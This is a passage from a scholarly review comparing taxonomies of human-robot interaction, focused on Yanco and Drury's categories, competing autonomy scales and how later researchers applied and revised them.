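The scale also distinguishes "executive control", where the operator sends the delivery robot to a ward and leaves, from "supervisory control", where the operator monitors it throughout and can override it. Supervisory control is the higher level, although the operator is busier. Beer and colleagues ranked the levels by how much of the sensing, planning and acting the robot does, and a monitored robot may do all of it. A robot that calls for help at a blocked corridor fits a third level, where control is shared but the robot takes the initiative in asking.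 The hour therefore contains several levels, and this scale, like the 1978 one, has no rule for summarising them.

Onnasch and Roesler (2020), in *A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction*, objected that this framework applies only to service robots and has no separate place for analysing information. They also listed Yanco and Drury's percentage among the categories that are hard to apply to actual cases. They gave no example, but the wheelchair would be one.

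Their alternative returns to the four stages of the 2000 model and reduces the ten points at each stage to low, medium and high so that researchers can apply it quickly. They did not rate either of the robots discussed here, but their definitions suggest the following values.

| Stage | Delivery robot driving itself | Delivery robot with the operator steering | Wheelesley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High | Medium | Medium |
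| Analysing information | High | Low | Medium |
| Making decisions | High | Low | Medium |
| Carrying out actions | High | Low | High |

This is more informative than 75% for Wheelesley because it separates the decisions, which the chair shares with its user, from the movement of the wheels, which the chair handles by itself. But two people could easily disagree about the entries, because Onnasch and Roesler described the ends of the scale, no autonomy and complete autonomy, but not where low becomes medium or medium becomes high. They had criticised a 1990 scheme by Granda and colleagues for the same omission, because it did not specify how much autonomy separated "supervised" from "adaptive" robots.

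The operator who watches is again hard to classify. The robot gathers and analyses all the information it needs, which suggests a rating of "high", but the operator gathers and analyses the same information from the camera. Onnasch and Roesler infer how much the person does from the robot's level at each stage, so a high rating cannot show that the person is also working hard.

### When robot and operator are both busy

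Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) challenge that assumption in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*. They reviewed 500 papers that mentioned autonomy, published up to July 2023 in two conferences and two journals on human-robot interaction. Only 235 defined the word or implied a definition. Another 238 used it purely as a label, as in "autonomous robot", and the remaining 27 mentioned it only in summaries of other work or in connection with human autonomy.

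Of the 235 papers, 178 (76%) treated autonomy as the absence of an operator's involvement while the robot is running, which Kim and colleagues call operational autonomy. AUTONOMY in the HRI taxonomy is of this type, as are the six levels of driving automation that papers on self-driving cars often use. The next most common definitions were shared control, in 49 papers, and the robot's ability to reason or make decisions, in 34. A paper could be counted under more than one definition. Most papers had a single annotator, who consulted colleagues on ambiguous cases, so the exact counts are less certain than the large gap between operational autonomy and the other definitions.

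The different meanings of "autonomy" may explain why some results seem to contradict each other. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another in which it reduced trust. They think the first study measured how little people intervened and the second measured the robot's mental abilities.

They mainly argue against what they call a zero-sum view, in which 90% human involvement implies 10% robot involvement. They propose two separate scales. One is how little the operator is involved. The other, intentional autonomy, is the extent to which the robot works towards a goal it represents internally. A teleoperated robot is low on both, because the operator is fully involved and the robot would do nothing without one. A robot vacuum is high on both. A robot that wanders at random needs no operator but has no goal, so it is high on the first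 scale and low on the second.

A swarm of drones is the clearest counterexample to the zero-sum view. The operator may direct the swarm all the time while the drones constantly work out how to carry out those directions. If a person must be in control throughout, the swarm has AUTONOMY=0% and INTERVENTION=100%, the same values as a robot that only obeys a joystick. But someone designing an interface for the swarm has to show what the drones have decided to do, a problem that doesn't arise with the joystick robot.

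Kim and colleagues attribute the zero-sum view to a 2007 paper by Huang on ALFUS and a 2022 study of care robots, not to Yanco and Drury, and they cite neither version of the HRI taxonomy. Their criticism fits the taxonomy better than it fits ALFUS, where it can apply only to the dimension of independence from people. They do cite two later studies of robot failures that Yanco co-wrote. In one of them, from 2016, Brooks, Begum and Yanco varied how long an operator neglected the robot and treated longer neglect as greater autonomy, so Yanco had by then adopted one of the alternatives that the 2004 paper mentioned.

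Kim and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of shared autonomy. In exchanged control, only one party acts at a time, as when a person carries a robot vacuum from room to room and it cleans each room alone. In simultaneous control, both act at once, as when a robot arm picks items off a shelf while a person sets its speed and direction. The percentage works for exchanged control because time can be divided between robot and operator, as in the delivery robot's hour. Wheelesley's hour can't be divided this way because its control is simultaneous.

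The two-scale proposal has its own weakness, since involvement has no unit on either scale and Kim and colleagues place their example robots on a diagram by judgement. The robot's goal-directed involvement looks especially hard to measure, because an assessor would have to establish whether the robot represents its goal. Only 3 of the 235 papers defined autonomy this way, so there is little practice to draw on.

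### What the percentage does well

The percentage avoids that weakness because it has a unit. A robot that switches between operator control and autonomous operation can also record it automatically. If the software logs each time the operator takes the controls and each time the robot resumes, it can calculate AUTONOMY by adding up the intervals. The second-by-second coding of operators' activities at the 2002 rescue competition was close to such a record.

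A log is also more reliable than people's impressions of autonomy, because a robot's appearance or a story about it would not affect the number of minutes logged. Kim and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged a robot to be more autonomous and intelligent when it looked more human and when they had read a story about it instead of only a manual.

Because the percentage is continuous, it can reflect improvements that don't change a robot's position on the ranked scales. If better software halves the operator's steering time from 6 minutes to 3, AUTONOMY rises from 90% to 95%. The robot would keep the same levels on the 1978 and 2014 scales, and it would stay "high" at every stage on Onnasch and Roesler's.

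Ranges are also useful for robots that have several modes, like Team B's, or whose independence varies over time. A delivery robot that needs no help at night but a lot during visiting hours might have AUTONOMY=60–100%. The range does not show how often the robot is near either end, so a reader would still want the average.

The measure needs a different fix for the wheelchair. The log could separately record when the robot is working and when the person is working, without requiring the two percentages to sum to 100%. Wheelesley would then score close to 100% on both, and the time the delivery robot spends waiting at a door would no longer count toward its score. A third record, of when the operator is watching, would distinguish the two versions of the 90% robot, though the software would need some evidence of attention, such as whether the camera view was open.

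INTERVENTION is the time a person *must* control the robot, but a log records only when someone did. In an hour of operation, a cautious operator might steer for 20 minutes and a confident one for 6, which would give the same robot 67% or 90% autonomy. Testing the robot with several operators and reporting the range of results would at least show how much the figure depends on the operator.

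## How later researchers used and revised the taxonomy

Some later researchers cite the taxonomy for a single idea, others sort data with its categories, and others have built new schemes from it. The last two uses are more informative because they show which categories people could use as Yanco and Drury defined them.

### Passing citations

Chen and Ilbeigi, in *A Taxonomy-based Approach to Analyze the impacts of Automation*, classify Jaibot, a construction robot made by Hilti. They rate its physical proximity as "approaching" because the worker and the robot share a space and work closely without touching. They cite Yanco and Drury's 2004 paper for this rating, along with the paper by Huttenrauch and Eklundh that proposed the value. The rest of the passage draws more on Onnasch and Roesler's scheme, which includes the electronic input and visual output entries that Chen and Ilbeigi also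 fill in.

*Social Mediation through Robots* (2024), a review of robots meant to improve how groups of people interact, lists the 2004 paper among more than 400 references. Such citations show that researchers know the taxonomy, but not whether they could use it to classify a system.

### Sorting 310 papers

*Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (Robinson, Tidd and colleagues, 2023) is the largest application of the taxonomy. It reviews 310 papers from 2010 to 2020 on robots that use cameras to respond to people, and records nine categories from the 2004 version for each paper. For autonomy, it uses the ten-level scale by Beer, Fisk and Rogers instead of the taxonomy's percentage.

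Some categories hardly varied. In 281 papers one person worked with one robot, and in 309 the person and the robot were in the same place at the same time. This is partly because the reviewers excluded teleoperated robots and required the camera to capture a person. Other categories varied more. The robot was functional in 203 papers, anthropomorphic in 104 and zoomorphic in 3. Task criticality was low in 271, medium in 32 and high in only 7, and functional robots tended to do the more critical tasks.

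Robinson and colleagues also rated each paper with their own score for complexity, risk and importance. These scores showed a similar pattern, with 249 papers rated low, but they only weakly support the criticality ratings because both measures depend on the same reviewers' judgement of risk.

Task type was the hardest category to apply. The reviewers found little consistency between studies, so they grouped the papers into six application areas, such as gesture recognition and object handover. These areas describe the camera's purpose more than the robot's job. For example, gesture recognition includes both a drone that takes off when someone raises an arm and a robot that drops toppings onto a pizza.

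They also had to extend the proximity category. The value they used most, for 186 papers, was "interacting", which is not on Yanco and Drury's list. The 2004 values describe movement and contact, so none clearly fits someone who stands still and gestures at a robot arm.

The figures for groups are less reliable. Robinson and colleagues counted 307 papers as having homogeneous robot teams, but nearly all of those papers had only one robot, and Yanco and Drury meant the category only for systems with several. The number of papers with more than one robot was 9 according to the human-robot ratio but 13 according to the interaction pattern. The reviewers placed every paper in a pattern with either one person or one robot, although their list includes a 2016 paper by Zhang and Vaughan with "multi-human multi-robot interaction" in its title. Two raters who checked a tenth of the papers agreed completely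 on which to include, but deciding that is easier than choosing these values.

### Asking developers

In *An explorative study on how human-robot interaction is taken into account*, Aschenbrenner, van Tol and colleagues (2021) used the taxonomy to survey robot builders at small companies and in student teams at Delft University of Technology. Eleven teams replied, with 68 members in total, but only four of the teams were companies. The questionnaire covered five phases of a robot's life: design, installation, normal operation, adjustment and failure handling.

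For each phase, the teams reported whether the person and the robot were "active", "supportive" or "inactive". Aschenbrenner and colleagues credit these roles to Yanco and Drury, but the roles in the 2004 taxonomy are supervisor, operator, teammate, mechanic and bystander. The study therefore can't show whether developers find Yanco and Drury's roles useful.

Dividing the answers by phase showed that the main users during normal operation included patients and assembly-line workers, while mostly technicians handled failures. Yanco and Drury's taxonomy allows a system to have several roles but has no way to record when each one applies.

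The answers also suggest that developers neglect bystanders. Five teams said their robot would have bystanders whom they did not take into account, four said they did take bystanders into account, and two said there were none. One company building a robot to carry out medical procedures described the patient's responsibility as "To not disturb the robot during operation". Some companies declined to take part because they thought their robots were too autonomous for the questions to apply, so the teams that replied may have been more interested in users than most.

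### Onnasch and Roesler's revision

Onnasch and Roesler made the most thorough revision in their own taxonomy, published online in 2020. They wanted to explain why experiments on similar questions reach different results, and thought researchers could compare studies only if everyone chose from the same fixed values. They praised Yanco and Drury's morphology category for having such values, and criticised task type for lacking them. The robotic vision reviewers' experience supports this criticism.

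Onnasch and Roesler give the example of two experiments on whether people recognise a robot's action sooner when it moves like a human. Kuz and colleagues found that they did, but Riek and colleagues found that machine-like movement worked better. In the first experiment, participants watched a simulated factory arm and predicted where it would put an object. In the second, they watched videos of a humanoid torso making gestures. Onnasch and Roesler classified both experiments, found that they differed in field of application, task and the robot's appearance, and concluded that they were too different to compare. This is a good reason not to treat the results as contradictory, but two studies that differ in three ways can't show which difference mattered.

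The next table shows what happened to each of Yanco and Drury's categories.

| Yanco and Drury's category | In Onnasch and Roesler's taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Robot morphology | Kept, still without "caricatured", but rated separately for appearance, communication, movement and context |
| Physical proximity | Kept, including "none", but with a new meaning for "following" |
| Time | Kept as synchronous or asynchronous |
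| Space | Covered by physical proximity |
| Task type | Changed to eight fixed values |
| Interaction role | Changed: no mechanic, and two kinds of teammate |
| Human-robot ratio | Changed to equal numbers, more people or more robots |
| Autonomy | Changed to low, medium or high at four stages |
| Criticality | Left out |
| Decision support | Left out |
| Shared interaction | Left out |
| Robot team composition | Left out |

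The eight task types are information exchange, precision, physical load reduction, transport, manipulation, cognitive stimulation, emotional stimulation and physical stimulation. They separate a rescue robot, which mainly exchanges information, from a bomb-disposal robot, which mainly manipulates an object. Exploring Mars also counts as information exchange, but a separate category for the field of application distinguishes it from rescue work. This category restores application, which Yanco and Drury had dropped from Agah's scheme in 2002.

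Onnasch and Roesler also added a category for communication channels, which the 2004 taxonomy lacked. It records whether a person gives commands electronically, mechanically, by sound or by visible gestures.

Dividing morphology into four aspects lets researchers describe mixed designs. Onnasch and Roesler give the example of R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, which looks and moves like a machine but has beeps that can remind people of an animal, and is treated by other characters as a comrade. The division also helps describe the two experiments on movement, which both compared human-like with machine-like motion in a single robot. Yanco and Drury's single value for morphology would not show what had changed.

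Onnasch and Roesler's simpler ratio is a step backwards. Yanco and Drury did not reduce their fraction of people to robots because two people can give conflicting orders, but under the new scheme two people with two robots get the same value as one person with one robot. Onnasch and Roesler suggest adding the actual numbers, because controlling a swarm of 100 robots is very different from controlling two, but the numbers alone would not show whether the people agree on their orders first, as Yanco and Drury's shared interaction category did.

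They removed the mechanic because they consider repair something a person does to a robot, not an interaction with it. This seems too narrow. One of the student teams at Delft planned error codes and a flashing red light for the people who service its robot, who would have to interpret these signals. Distinguishing two kinds of teammate is a more useful change. A collaborator depends on the robot's actions from moment to moment, like a worker welding a part that the robot holds. A cooperator shares the robot's goal but has a separate job on the same assembly line.

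The new meaning of "following" could cause confusion, because two reviews that both report "following" might be counting different things. Onnasch and Roesler define it as stable physical contact over a long period, as when someone steers a robot with a joystick mounted on it. In Yanco and Drury's order, following involves less contact than approaching or touching, which fits a robot that trails a shopper down an aisle.

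### The objection to decision support

Onnasch and Roesler object that the taxonomy's decision support category has no predefined levels, which is true, since Yanco and Drury used open lists of sensors. They also argue that supporting decisions is not a main purpose of human-robot interaction, because robots traditionally take over manual work and leave the thinking to people.

The second objection applies well to a factory, where a worker standing beside a robot arm can see what it is holding and where it is moving. The list of sensor data sent to the worker might be empty, which would reveal little about how well the two work together.

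Onnasch and Roesler's objection to the decision support category applies poorly to a robot that someone drives from another room. The operator does most of the thinking, as they say, but has only the information on the screen to work with, which is a reason to record what the screen shows. The objection seems to treat decision support as a job the robot does, whereas Yanco and Drury used the term for the sensor information that an interface gives its operator.

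They also can't treat remote robots as a special case, because they wanted a taxonomy that applies to all kinds of interaction, and their examples include search and rescue, bomb disposal and Mars exploration. Their first task type, information exchange, consists of gathering and analysing information and passing it to a person, but they classify how it arrives only as tactile, acoustic or visual. The four rescue teams from 2002 would all be "visual", although one operator had only live video and another had video, laser readings and a map.

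Yanco and Drury's later three-year study of rescue competitions relied on display features that their taxonomy leaves out, which suggests that the taxonomy should describe the interface in more detail. A reasonable compromise would be to require a decision-support entry only when the operator can't see the robot directly.

### Adding structure and surroundings

Parashar, Sanneman and colleagues (2020), in *A Taxonomy for Characterizing Modes of Interactions in Goal-driven, Human-robot Teams*, considered Yanco and Drury's categories important but objected that the taxonomy puts them all on one level. A flat list can't show that the type of task is usually fixed before anyone designs the system, whereas the way a group agrees on its commands is a choice that may depend on the task.

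Their scheme therefore has three levels: context, local dynamics and effects. The context is the task, the team and the environment. Local dynamics are choices made within that context, such as who makes decisions and how members communicate. The effects are the level of autonomy and the amount of detail that team members should share. Yanco and Drury treat autonomy as one more description of a system, but in this scheme a designer works it out from everything else.

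Parashar and colleagues also split criticality into whether a task is critical to the mission and whether it is critical to human safety. "Low" means neither, "medium" means only the mission, "high" means only safety, and "severe" means both. A Mars rover would be medium, because its failure could ruin the mission without hurting anyone. Yanco and Drury's definition, based on harm to people, would rate it low. But the new scale doesn't distinguish degrees of danger, as the old one did. Delivering a hospital's laboratory samples and rescuing people could both be "severe", though Yanco and Drury rated hospital delivery medium and rescue high.

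The new communication category is more detailed than the distinction between "team" and "multiple". It separates robots that notice only changes in their surroundings, robots that watch one another, and robots that exchange messages over a limited or unlimited range. The scheme covers only teams with a shared goal, but for those teams it would settle whether robots that merely avoid each other are communicating.

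Parashar and colleagues' biggest addition is the environment, which they classify as cooperative, neutral or adversarial; static or dynamic; and structured or unstructured. They compare a search through a damaged building with work on an assembly line. The searchers don't know the layout and may face falling debris or hostile people. On the assembly line the task is well defined, but workers may change how they do it, and the robots have to adapt. Yanco and Drury expected the task's name to convey such conditions. The new scheme includes them as explicit categories, though several of its categories still have no fixed values, and the two scenarios only illustrate the scheme and don't test it.

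Rodrigues, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *A multidimensional taxonomy for human-robot interaction in construction*, repeated the complaint about structure and added that Yanco and Drury's taxonomy has no category for the environment and no list of tasks. Both matter on a building site, where several crews work at once around something that can't be moved. Their taxonomy has 16 categories, drawn from a systematic review of several industries and grouped under team, task and environment.

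They also found the two newer schemes too general. Parashar and colleagues treat construction as a single task type, so their scheme doesn't separate drilling from bricklaying. Onnasch and Roesler include emotional stimulation, which a robot is unlikely to provide on a building site, and their only settings are field and laboratory. The unused task types do little harm because researchers can ignore them. The lack of detail about the site is a better reason for a specialised scheme, but the more closely a scheme fits construction, the harder it is to compare a construction robot with a hospital one.

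Baraka, Alves-Oliveira and Ribeiro (2019) list the taxonomy among the four frameworks on which they based *An extended framework for characterizing social robots*. They say that it covers the role a robot can have, although Yanco and Drury's roles belong to people. Their own framework classifies the robot's role in relation to the person and records how long and how often people interact with the robot. Yanco and Drury's time category would not distinguish a robot museum guide that someone meets once from a robot companion that someone lives with for years.

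Redfield, at the US Naval Research Laboratory, charted many robotics taxonomies in a common format as a first step towards a shared system. Researchers who try to repeat an experiment need such a system to identify how their robot, task and surroundings differ from the original ones. Redfield found the existing taxonomies "deeply fragmented in structure and form" and left combining them for later work. The chart of Yanco and Drury's taxonomy shows the seven categories from 2002 but not the four from 2004.

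### Newer reviews

Some recent reviews draw on successors to Yanco and Drury's taxonomy or develop their own. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023), a review of how robots can signal where they are about to move, cites Onnasch and Roesler.

*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a review of how humanoid robots work with each other and with people, sets out six dimensions of its own. It describes existing taxonomies based on task allocation, system architecture, and technology or application as useful but narrower. Two of its six dimensions resemble Yanco and Drury's categories. Physical coupling (none, a shared space, or contact through an object or a body) is close to their physical proximity category, and system scale is related to their human-robot ratio.

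Another dimension, which has no counterpart in the 2004 taxonomy, records whether the evidence comes from a physical humanoid, a simulated one, some other physical or simulated robot, or an abstract software agent. This distinction is needed because results from other robots don't capture problems such as keeping balance or touching people with the whole body. Only a physical humanoid can fall on someone, but under Yanco and Drury's taxonomy both physical and simulated humanoids would be "anthropomorphic".
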